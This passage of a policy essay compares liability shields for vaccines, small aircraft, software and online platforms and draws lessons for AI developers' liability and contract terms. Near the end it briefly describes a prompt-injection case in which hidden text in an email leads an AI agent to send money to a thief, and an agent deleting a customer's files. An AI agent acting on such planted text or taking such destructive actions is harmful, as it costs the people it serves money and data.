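Finkelstein's *Health Policy and Technological Change* (2003) appears to contradict this study. She examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable and found that they added 1.2 to 1.3 clinical trials a year for each affected disease, about 2.5 times the earlier average of about 0.5. Two of the policies expanded the market: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and the 1993 Medicare coverage of flu vaccine. The third, the 1986 Act, added 0.77 to 0.84 trials a year on its own, about half as many as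 the other two policies.

| Extra clinical trials a year | Liability shield | Policies that expanded demand |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein, per disease | 0.77 to 0.84 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, per vaccine type | about 1.4 (not significant) | about 3.2 |

The two studies largely agree. Both imply that the shield had roughly half the effect of policies that brought in more customers, and the uncertainty range around Kim and colleagues' estimate includes Finkelstein's. The studies appear to conflict partly because they label the shield differently. Finkelstein calls it a "demand-side" incentive because it raises the profit on each dose sold, whereas Kim and colleagues call it a "supply-side" policy because it lowers manufacturers' costs. A reader who compared only the summaries could easily think that Finkelstein's 2.5 referred to subsidies alone.

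The remaining differences come from how the two studies used the data. Both took their trials from the same trade publication, but Finkelstein followed them until 1999 and compared the affected diseases with up to 26 others. She counted a trial of a combination vaccine once for each disease, whereas Kim and colleagues did not count it for any of the vaccine types it combined. Kim and colleagues may also have partly compared shielded vaccines with other shielded vaccines. Their comparison group includes separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, but Philipson and colleagues list the compensation tax on all three, which suggests that the programme covered them too.

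Much of the effect Finkelstein measured may come from pertussis vaccines alone. After the Act, trials increased for pertussis and diphtheria-tetanus (DT) vaccines but not for MMR or polio. DT had such low liability costs that its tax was only 6 cents, so the shield can't have saved its manufacturers much. DT trials more likely increased because companies often combine DT with pertussis vaccine, and each combined trial counted for both. Some of the pertussis trials might also have happened without the shield, since a 1985 expert report had already listed pertussis among the diseases for which a better vaccine was feasible within a decade.

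The pertussis trials also fit poorly with the Galasso–Luo model, in which lower liability weakens the incentive to replace a dangerous product with a safer one. A safer pertussis vaccine replaced DTP in the 1990s, after the shield had removed most of the liability. Perhaps manufacturers had expected lawsuits over any pertussis vaccine, however safe, and so saw no legal advantage in developing a new one before the shield. Another possible explanation is that the Act instructed the government to promote safer childhood vaccines. Neither study separates these explanations, because both count trials without recording whether the aim was greater safety.

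Finkelstein found no increase in patents or in pre-clinical trials, which test a product on animals. People in the industry told her that companies often shelve a vaccine after that stage because it does not look profitable, and can revive it if conditions change. This suggests the policies led companies to finish existing projects rather than start new lines of research. Approvals rose only after seven years or more, and that result did not hold in all her models. If AI labs responded similarly, a shield would mainly lead them to release capabilities they had already developed but held back.

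A shield that covers only some products can also influence which products firms develop. The Lyme disease vaccine LYMErix, which the FDA approved in 1998, fell outside the programme because the government had not recommended it for routine use. Reason reports that 121 people joined a class action against it in 1999. In 2001 an FDA review found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous, but the manufacturer withdrew it the following year. The company later settled by paying $1 million in legal fees, and the plaintiffs received nothing.

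Reason blames the lawyers, but the missing recommendation probably also reduced sales, and a product with low sales is less worth defending in court. The case does not show whether the vaccine would have survived with only the shield or only the recommendation.

### When a regulator already checks safety

Philipson and colleagues offer the clearest economic argument for a shield. In their model, when buyers underestimate a product's risk, liability gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product safer. It also raises the price, which stops people from buying too much. A regulator can achieve the same two results by enforcing a high enough safety standard and informing buyers about the remaining risk. Liability then only makes the product more expensive, and some people who would benefit from it go without.

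The argument depends on the regulator requiring more safety than liability alone would produce. Suppose liability alone would lead a manufacturer to limit serious reactions to 10 per million doses. If the FDA allows only 5, removing liability leaves the rate at 5 and lowers the price. If the FDA allows 20, removing liability lets the rate rise from 10 towards 20, and the lower price may not be worth the extra injuries.

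Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's standard is the stricter one. As evidence, they note that companies seldom run more clinical trials than the agency demands. This is suggestive, but a company can take care in ways that don't show up in the number of trials, such as looking for rare reactions after a product goes on sale. The economists acknowledge that liability can make up for poor enforcement by the regulator, in which case a shield could reduce safety.

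Prices moved as the model predicts. The pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines fell by 22 to 31 per cent, while prices of the less litigated DT and oral polio vaccines stayed level or rose. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on prices, perhaps because they averaged heavily and lightly litigated vaccines together.

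Philipson and colleagues estimate that the lower price of DTP raised its total value to buyers and sellers by about 11 per cent. They assume that vaccine buyers respond to price as drug buyers do when a patent expires. Many states require these vaccines for school, so buyers may respond less, which would make the gain smaller.

The programme also seems to have delivered money to injured people more cheaply than the courts. Manning estimated that manufacturers had spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a patient. From 1989 to 2009 the programme paid about $2.3 billion in compensation and $140 million in lawyers' fees. The fees came to about 6 cents per dollar of compensation, though this excludes the cost of running the programme. The average award was about $1 million, compared with $420,000 in the early 1980s. Some of the difference may reflect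 more serious injuries.

### Were later vaccines less safe?

If the shield weakened safety, vaccines introduced after it should cause more harm than older ones. Two comparisons reached opposite answers.

Philipson and colleagues divided the number of adverse events reported between 1990 and 2006 by the number of children of the recommended age. The five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and the eight introduced later averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the shield did not lead to more dangerous vaccines.

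DeLong (2013), in *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?*, compared eight vaccines licensed before the Act with 21 licensed after it and found that adverse events were about twice as common with the later group. She concluded that safety deteriorated and that lawsuits and regulation work best together. But this is a conference abstract, and DeLong was still testing whether the newer vaccines prevent more serious diseases, which might justify a higher risk. She wrote that she expected to find no such difference.

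A deeper problem with both comparisons is that reports of adverse events are not proof of harm. The national system that Philipson and colleagues used accepts reports from manufacturers, doctors, patients and others without establishing whether the vaccine caused the event. The Act itself made reporting compulsory for doctors and manufacturers, and people may be quicker to report a reaction to an unfamiliar vaccine.

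The products also differ. A chickenpox vaccine for toddlers and a human papillomavirus vaccine for adolescents have different side effects for reasons unrelated to the law. A better test would follow one type of vaccine as its liability changed and compare it with a similar type that stayed unprotected. Neither study gives a reliable answer about safety, and the conflict between them shows how much the result depends on which vaccines a researcher selects.

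### Drugs and pandemic products

Congress has not given ordinary prescription drugs a comparable shield. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval does not generally prevent patients from suing over a drug's warnings. A year earlier, *Riegel v. Medtronic* had protected the makers of many medical devices. Philipson and colleagues see little economic reason for the difference, since the FDA tests both kinds of product before sale.

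Courts have usually treated drugs as unavoidably unsafe and rejected claims over their design, so most drug lawsuits are about warnings. These lawsuits can still be expensive. In 2007, Merck set up a $4.85 billion settlement fund for patients who had suffered heart attacks or strokes while taking its painkiller Vioxx. Supporters of preemption argue that liability over warnings leads manufacturers to warn patients too much.

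Products for public health emergencies have the broadest protection. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the government grant immunity to companies that make or supply vaccines, drugs, devices and protective masks for an emergency. The main exception is for wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries apply to a separate compensation programme. Reason opposes exposing manufacturers to more lawsuits, but describes the programme as too slow and rigid. People had filed about 14,000 claims with it over COVID-19 vaccines. Americans have received more than a billion doses of those vaccines, by Reason's count.

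Companies developed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly under this legal immunity. But governments had also promised to buy huge numbers of doses, so we can learn little from this case about the effect of immunity alone.

### Old aircraft and careful pilots

Small aircraft stay in use for decades, so before 1994 a manufacturer could be sued over a crash in a plane it had sold in the 1940s. Annual sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and Cessna and Beech, two of the leading manufacturers, stopped making them because of the liability risk. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects manufacturers from most claims over aircraft that have fewer than 20 seats and are at least 18 years old, and the average plane in use was older than that.

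Helland and Tabarrok (2008) report in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech started making small planes again soon after the Act, and industry-wide production rose substantially. This fits the view that liability had been keeping products off the market. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and a growing economy may also have contributed to the increase.

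The study mainly tested whether owners and pilots take more care when they cannot sue. This is usually hard to measure, because a change in liability also changes what the manufacturer does. Here the manufacturer had designed and sold the plane at least 18 years earlier, so only the users' incentives changed. The economists had records of more than 210,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to represent the whole fleet.

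In their model, an owner invests in safety until the cost of a little more care equals what it saves the owner in expected losses. Suppose extra maintenance costs $3,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 million accident by half a percentage point, reducing expected losses by $5,000 a year. If the owner expects to recover half of any loss from the manufacturer, the maintenance saves the owner only $2,500 a year and isn't worth buying. Once the plane is 18 years old, the owner bears the full loss, and the maintenance becomes worthwhile.

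The published version of the study (2012) found that ending manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The earlier version reports that people flew the exempted planes less often, and less often at night, and that they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Pilots already had their own lives to protect, so it is surprising that the right to sue made any difference to them.

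However, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), most of the improvement came from changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. Reducing accidents by reducing flights is a smaller gain than making the same number of flights safer, because the cancelled trips had some value to the people who would have made them.

The result supports a prediction from De Chiara and colleagues' model, that doctors who are liable for errors will check an AI system's advice more carefully. It also suggests that some doctors would use the system less. But it does not show that a shield for AI labs would improve safety overall. The aircraft manufacturers could do little about planes they had sold long ago. A lab, however, can retrain a model, add a filter or block a customer at any time, and a shield would weaken its incentive to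 do so.

Open weights are a closer match to old aircraft, because the developer gives up control when it releases them. But a developer that knew a shield was coming would have less reason to make the model safe before release. The aviation law limited this problem by keeping manufacturers liable for the first 18 years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a dollar of damages 18 years from now costs a manufacturer only about 30 cents today, so losing that distant liability changes the design of a new plane less than losing the early liability would. Most AI models are out of date long before 18 years have passed. A shield that began after a year or two might cover little of a model's useful life, and one that began at release would lack the delay that limited the problem in aviation.

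Users also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A pilot has training and can inspect the plane. A person in a mental health crisis who confides in a chatbot can't be expected to take more care when the law changes, and a bystander can't take any precautions.

### The bill to remove the vaccine shield

Some members of Congress now want to reverse the 1986 decision. The U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026), which Rand Paul introduced in February, would keep the compensation programme but let people sue without applying to it first. They could receive money from the programme or from a lawsuit, but not both. The bill would repeal the special limits on manufacturers' liability and end the PREP Act's protection for COVID-19 vaccines. It was still in committee in August 2026.

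Rand Paul argues for his End the Vaccine Carveout Act on the grounds that vaccine manufacturers enjoy legal protections that other companies do not (*Dr. Rand Paul Introduces the End the Vaccine Carveout Act*, Rand Paul's Senate office, 2026). Public health experts have warned that the bill could severely reduce vaccine production and distribution (*Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

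Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that production would fall, but they do not predict by how much, because the market has changed since 1988 and restoring liability may not simply reverse the effect of removing it. Manufacturers could end up worse off in one respect than before 1986, because the bill does not repeal the tax that funds the programme, and they would pay for both no-fault compensation and lawsuits. If they could not pass the extra cost on to customers, low-profit vaccines would be the most likely to be discontinued.

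### What came with the shields

The vaccine manufacturers did not receive protection for nothing. They already needed FDA approval before selling a vaccine, and the 1986 Act added several other safeguards:

- Doctors and manufacturers must report certain injuries to the government, which makes the reports public without patients' names.
- Manufacturers must keep records of every batch and report a test that reveals a serious hazard within 24 hours. Someone who falsifies or hides these records can face a fine or prison.
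- The government must order the recall of a dangerous batch, and a company that disobeys can pay up to $100,000 a day.
- The government had to commission independent studies of the injuries that vaccines might cause.

The aviation law was less demanding, but it left important claims intact. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator. People on the ground and passengers on medical flights can still sue the manufacturer. The law also shifted more of the legal risk to pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners, so victims may still have someone else to sue.

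An AI shield could copy some of these conditions more easily than others. The statute could require a lab to keep records of each model version and report serious failures, and could revoke its immunity if it hid test results. One sentence would be enough to preserve claims by bystanders. The lack of a regulator for general AI models is a bigger problem, because Philipson and colleagues' argument for a shield depends on someone else having verified the product's safety. Without that check, a shield would remove one incentive for safety without a definite replacement.

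A compensation programme would also be harder to design for AI. Vaccines cause a limited range of reactions, usually soon after a recorded injection, so experts can list them in a table. A general model might contribute to a suicide, a wrong drug dose or a stolen password, sometimes months after the conversation. A tax on API requests could fund the programme, but it would raise nothing from open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

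## Software and online platforms with little liability

Congress passed special laws to protect the makers of vaccines and small aircraft. American software companies have mostly done without such a law, because ordinary contract and tort law already spare them from paying for most of the damage their products cause. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for content that other people supply, but not for faulty code. Neither that statute nor the ordinary law that protects software companies fits AI developers perfectly.

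### Why software companies rarely pay for defects

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that shut down its customers' computers and disrupted transport and other services. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, puts the losses at about $10 billion and reports that commentators largely agree the company had cut corners. According to Musser, vendors are not liable for the vast majority of financial losses from defective software, so the victims bear most of these losses themselves.

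Software developers face little liability mainly because of the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. Courts justify the rule on the grounds that it prevents a moment's inattention from creating unlimited claims by strangers, and that it leaves buyers and sellers to settle by contract who pays if a product fails. Most software that does not control a machine can cause only financial loss, for example by crashing a computer or leaking data, so the rule gives its developers close to complete immunity. The rule varies by state, though. When customers sued Target over a data breach, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not automatically block the claims.

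Licence terms give vendors a second defence. These terms routinely disclaim warranties and tort liability, or limit how much a customer can recover, and courts usually enforce them even if the customer had no chance to negotiate. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* traces this to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state sales law, which gives buyers and sellers wide freedom to set their own terms. A customer could still sue a vendor that had expressly promised secure software, but Musser observes that very few vendors make that promise.

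Doubt over whether software counts as a product also helps vendors that sell code on its own. Courts have allowed claims over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection, but in those cases the code was part of a physical object.

Licence terms and the economic loss rule block claims from different victims. If an accounting program deletes a month of invoices, the business that bought it has accepted a licence limiting the vendor's liability. The business's suppliers, who now get paid late, accepted no licence, but the economic loss rule bars their claims because they lost only money. If similar code made a hospital pump give a patient an overdose, neither defence would work, because the patient signed no licence and suffered a physical injury.

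Government agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission sometimes penalise companies for poor security, but those cases do not compensate victims. In 2020, a commission created by Congress proposed liability for some security flaws, and in 2023 the Biden administration called for a broader law, but Congress has passed neither.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. A company loses this protection if it helps create the unlawful content. Daily Journal gives the example of Roommates.com, which required users to state protected characteristics, such as their sex, in a drop-down menu. A federal appeals court found that the site had actively helped create discriminatory content.

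Many lawyers think Section 230 does not shield a company from liability for its chatbot's answers, because the company's own model writes them. GZERO Media reports that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a hearing. Others argue that the user's prompt supplies the substance and the model only elaborates on it.

Two decisions that one federal judge issued on the same day in March 2026 show where Section 230's protection might end. Both concerned fraudulent share adverts on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and the judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs there alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements, and he refused to apply Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had provided the idea, but that the wording was "still the creation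 of Meta".

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that, under *Bouck*, Section 230 could still protect a model when it repeats existing material word for word, but not when it writes new text. If other courts agree, a lab would have a legal reason to build search tools that quote web pages instead of advisers that compose their own answers.

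The plaintiffs in *Bouck* still lost. In June the judge ruled that if Meta had helped to write the adverts, the case was about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a federal statute bars state-law suits of that kind. The decision does not cover every use of generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the same court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a site could use AI to moderate posts without losing its immunity.

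AI companies do not seem to be relying on Section 230. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI did not invoke it in a lawsuit over its chatbot, which a commentator took as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that by July 2026 courts were becoming more reluctant to apply the defence to generative AI early in a case.

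Platforms are also losing some of their protection. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's claim to immunity in a suit over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). In August a federal appeals court ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity. EFF warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that companies will face long, expensive cases before they can win. Immunity is valuable largely because it lets a company get out of a case early, which DuPont could not do when patients sued it over jaw implants.

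### Do innovative industries need a shield?

AI policy writer Dean Ball argues broadly for limiting liability in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025). He says innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims, citing COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers, social media and, above all, software. He considers software to have been the main driver of American innovation and growth for at least two decades, and warns that tort liability could bring that growth "to a dramatic halt".

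Ball's examples are all successes, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Nuclear power has had a federal limit on liability since 1957, but few people would call it fast-moving. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices have no general shield and still innovate. Small aircraft do fit his argument, since their production recovered after the 1994 law.

An industry's success could also lead to liability protection, because successful companies have the money to lobby for it. But the timing of the best-known liability shields does not fit this explanation well. Vaccine and aircraft manufacturers got theirs when companies were leaving the market, and Section 230 became law years before Facebook or YouTube existed. Lobbying may matter more for keeping these protections than for getting Congress to pass them.

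A more serious problem is that software would probably have grown quickly under stricter liability rules too. Another copy costs almost nothing to make, vendors can often repair defects remotely, and a spreadsheet rarely injures anyone. In the Galasso–Luo model, a shield against injury claims changes very little when the probability of injury is close to zero.

Liability for financial losses would have been different, because a vendor that had to compensate everyone affected by a mistake like CrowdStrike's might not survive. Ball's argument therefore supports the economic loss rule better than it supports immunity from injury claims.

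A fair test of liability's effect would compare similar software under different liability rules. The code in trucks and heart monitors has long been subject to product liability, but it is a poor comparison for other software because it also carries greater risks and costs more to test. The EU's extension of product liability to software may eventually allow a better comparison.

In the full essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball says he would defend the current rules for traditional software but is unsure how long they should last for AI. One compromise he considers is a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practices. Another is a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk, and developers who take part receive a shield from tort claims.

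### What platforms did when Congress narrowed their shield

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. The law removed immunity from websites that knowingly assist trafficking and let victims sue over serious violations. It also made running a website with the intent of promoting prostitution a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

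Companies reacted before FOSTA took effect. Within hours of Congress passing the law on March 21, the discussion site Reddit banned several forums about escorts and paid dating (Reason, *Hours After FOSTA Passes, Reddit Bans 'Escorts' and 'SugarDaddy' Communities*). Two days later, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, explaining that anyone can misuse an online service and that it "can't take such risk" (Fortune, 2018).

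According to C-Fam, a campaign group, the escort site Cityvibe also shut down in those weeks, the Erotic Review closed its American advertising boards, VerifyHim removed one of its features, and Microsoft announced new terms of service for all its platforms. Brookings notes that companies also restricted services that had little or nothing to do with trafficking. Some of the closed sites had helped sex workers check clients and share safety information, according to Hacking//Hustling's *FOSTA in a Legal Context*.

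*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case for aggravated violations under FOSTA, and no victim had received damages under the new provision. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that older charges, such as money laundering, had worked well. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) concludes that the law's effects on company policies far exceeded its direct legal effects.

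The law's effect on safety is harder to determine. On April 6, five days before the law took effect, the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex adverts, after charging its founders with money laundering. GAO concluded that nobody can separate the law's effects from those of the seizure.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher studied the closures of Backpage and the Craigslist personals together in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (2022). Every American city lost both sites at about the same time, so the researchers could not compare affected cities with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared cities by the number of sex adverts each had on the two sites before the closures, which ranged from about 430 to 37,000 a month per 100,000 residents. If the closures affected crime, it should have changed more in the cities with the most adverts.

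Researchers found that FOSTA had no effect on prostitution arrests, trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women in 153 cities. They estimated that trafficking cases fell by 2.5 per cent and prostitution arrests rose by 5.7 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022). Their method would miss a change that affected all cities equally, and they acknowledge that their data record trafficking imperfectly.

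This was probably because advertisers and customers moved elsewhere. Adverts returned almost to their earlier level within six months, and offshore sites accounted for about three-quarters of the increase on the remaining sites. Users had similarly moved to Backpage in 2010, when Craigslist closed its adult section under pressure from state attorneys general. The offshore sites also made policing harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and according to an FBI document, agents became much less able to find victims and traffickers after it closed.

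FOSTA gives unusually direct evidence that legal risk can change what technology companies offer. Companies removed features within hours or days because of expected liability, much as suppliers abandoned implant makers before anyone had sued most of those suppliers. But the threat of prison probably had a stronger effect than damages alone would have. A company also loses less by closing a forum than by abandoning an AI capability that took years of research. FOSTA is therefore a better guide to which uses a lab might forbid than to which models it would train. If American labs did withdraw a capability, some users could switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model, as Backpage's users switched to other sites.

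### Security spending in theory

Software vendors have never faced a similar change in liability for defects, so researchers cannot compare their security spending before and after one. Most of what economists say about vendor liability comes from theoretical models.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making vendors pay for customers' losses, making them pay customers' costs of installing security fixes, and setting a minimum security standard. In the model, customers who do not install a fix also put other users at risk, because an attack can spread through a network. The best policy depends on how often hackers exploit a flaw before the vendor can fix it (a zero-day attack).

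If zero-day attacks are rare, making the vendor pay for customers' losses can increase both its security spending and social welfare, but a minimum security standard can work better. If the attacks are common, liability for losses does not help. Making the vendor pay part of customers' costs of installing fixes then works best, provided those costs are fairly low, because more customers install the fixes.

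August's shorter account, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains why liability for losses often fails. The vendor may spend more on security, but it also raises its price to reduce the number of users. It is better off without a customer who would bring in $5 but add $8 to the claims, even if the software would be very useful to that customer. The summary says that overall welfare "mostly decreases", a more negative conclusion than the 2011 paper's finding that welfare can rise when zero-day attacks are rare.

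Other models give mixed support for liability. *An Economic Study of the Effect of Android Platform Fragmentation* (2017) finds that phone makers spend too little on security for customers who ignore it, and that fines can correct this without necessarily raising prices. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) argues that the economic case for strict liability for mass-produced goods such as tyres does not extend to every type of software.

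### Security spending in the data

The available data mostly concern publicity, which also gives companies a reason to improve security. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly vendors fixed security flaws. Once a flaw became public, the chance that the vendor would release a fix at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source developers were quicker than companies that kept their code secret. These vendors had no general liability for financial losses, so liability is clearly not the only thing that leads developers to repair their products. But the study did not measure how hard vendors had tried to avoid the flaws in the first place.

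Laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches have had weaker effects. California passed the first such law in 2002. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, used records of the software behind 213,810 companies' websites to compare firms based in California with firms elsewhere. He found that the law led Californian firms to use server software that was only 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer. These companies held customers' data and mostly did not write the server software, so the result is weak evidence about vendors.

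Publicity may have had little effect because customers did not punish the companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no evidence that a retailer lost revenue after it disclosed a large breach. Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, but some other research reports a fall.

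Many of these laws do not require a company to report stolen data if the data were encrypted, and Murciano-Goroff cites earlier research showing that firms encrypted more where this exemption applied. Conditional immunity might likewise lead AI labs to do more of whatever the law specified, such as a particular safety test, whether or not it was the best way to prevent harm.

### Growth, safety and AI that acts on its own

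Software grew very fast while its makers paid for little of the damage it caused, so rapid innovation does not require strong liability. But this history does not show that weak liability caused the growth, let alone that injury claims would have prevented it.

The record on safety is less encouraging, because low liability did not lead vendors to make software secure enough to avoid large losses. Industry reports that Murciano-Goroff cites put the cost of American data breaches at $107 billion in 2017. Some of those breaches would have happened under any liability rule, and nobody has measured how many would have been prevented if vendors had had better incentives.

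This history is a fairly good guide to a lab's liability for a coding tool, whose customers accept a licence and mostly risk losing money. It is a worse guide to liability for an AI agent that sends emails, makes payments or controls equipment. Such an agent can harm people who never agreed to the developer's terms, and if it injures them, the economic loss rule will not protect the developer.

In a comment on Ball's essay, a reader raises a related objection to his contract system. Bystanders have no contract with the developer, and leaving them to bear the loss is also a policy choice, even though the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but the developer would have little reason to make those payments generous if bystanders could not sue.

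AI agents also expose a weakness in existing proposals for software liability. Nearly all cover only vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit). Musser compares CrowdStrike's update with the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which Russian-backed hackers hid malicious code in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. The Ukrainian company could be liable under these proposals, even though it almost certainly could not have stopped the hackers. CrowdStrike could not be liable, because no attacker was involved.

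An AI agent can fail because someone attacks it or because it makes a mistake. If an attacker hides text in an email that gets the agent to send money to a thief, the attacker has exploited a vulnerability. If the agent deletes a customer's files while trying to tidy them, there is no attacker, and most of the proposals would not apply. A law that covered only exploited vulnerabilities would give a lab a reason to spend more on resisting attacks than on preventing the agent's own mistakes.

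Musser would instead treat software development like a profession and let customers sue for something similar to malpractice. Developers would owe a duty of care only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one, which would keep the number of claims manageable. For AI, the rule could let a downstream firm recover its financial losses from a careless model provider, but a stranger whose money the agent lost would still have no claim.

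## What AI firms' contracts, filings and release choices show

Like software vendors, AI companies use contracts to limit what they owe when a product fails. Their terms of service show which legal risks a company covers for its customers and which it leaves to them. But lawyers draft these terms broadly, so the terms are better evidence of what a company wants to avoid paying for than of what it has decided to build.

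### What model providers promise their customers

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, a customer can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and the terms exclude lost profits and lost data. A medical start-up that paid $50,000 in that period could recover no more than that, even if the model's bad advice cost it millions. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

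Both companies also make the customer responsible for checking the model's answers. Anthropic's customers must decide where a human should review the answers and must warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

Intellectual property is the main exception to the liability cap. If someone sues a paying customer because the model's output infringes a copyright, Anthropic and OpenAI promise to cover the customer's losses. Microsoft made a similar promise in September 2023 to commercial customers of its Copilot assistants, provided they had used the product's built-in filters. By the end of that year, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered protection, though generally not to users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

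One likely reason a lab would accept unlimited liability for copyright and almost none for injuries is that it chose the training data, which its customers cannot inspect, whereas the risk of injury depends heavily on what each customer does with the model. Competition probably mattered too, because business customers could go to a provider that offered protection. Unlimited copyright liability could be expensive. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus its uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). That settlement resolved claims against Anthropic itself, not against its customers.

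These promises also influence how customers use the models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection from a customer that disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. Tsoy's model similarly predicted that a provider that bears liability will bargain over its customers' safety measures as well as the fee. Providers have accepted little liability to their customers for injuries, so they have less reason to bargain over measures to prevent them.

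In return, customers promise to cover some of the AI firms' losses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers who build applications, as a typical wrapper does, to cover OpenAI's losses from claims related to those applications. OpenAI changed the wording of its customer indemnity in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, but customers must still pay for claims arising from their use of the service. Anthropic's version covers claims over the customer's inputs and over breaches of Anthropic's usage rules. A patient's question to a medical chatbot is an input, so Anthropic might argue that this clause also covers an injury claim, but the wording is less clear than OpenAI's.

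Open-weight licences offer much less. OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

| | Anthropic's API terms | OpenAI's API terms | Apache 2.0 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes the customer | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions for serious misconduct | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Developer covers the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing |
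| Customer covers the developer for | Claims over inputs or broken usage rules | Claims over the customer's application, content or misuse | Claims over any warranty the customer adds |

A company that downloads the weights instead of paying for API access gives up protection against copyright claims. This could favour APIs even apart from the lab's own liability, because cautious business customers will pay for a model that comes with legal cover. Their fear of lawsuits then adds to the revenue a lab would lose by publishing its weights.

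None of these terms binds an injured person who never agreed to them. They decide only how the companies divide the bill.

### Forbidden uses and disclaimed uses

A provider worried about liability for medical uses can forbid them, allow them on conditions, or allow them and disclaim responsibility. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini API prohibited using it in clinical practice or to give medical advice. Anthropic's usage policy that year allowed consumer products to give health, legal or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed it first and users knew that AI was involved.

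OpenAI states in its current terms that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat illness. It requires clinicians using ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for healthcare organisations, to verify the output and use their own judgement rather than rely mainly on the output. It also bars them from using the product to analyse medical images, heart-monitor traces or genomic sequences.

These limits closely follow the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. OpenAI may therefore have set them mainly to avoid FDA review rather than lawsuits. Similar limits could also help it in court, so it is unclear from the wording alone how much each motive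 mattered.

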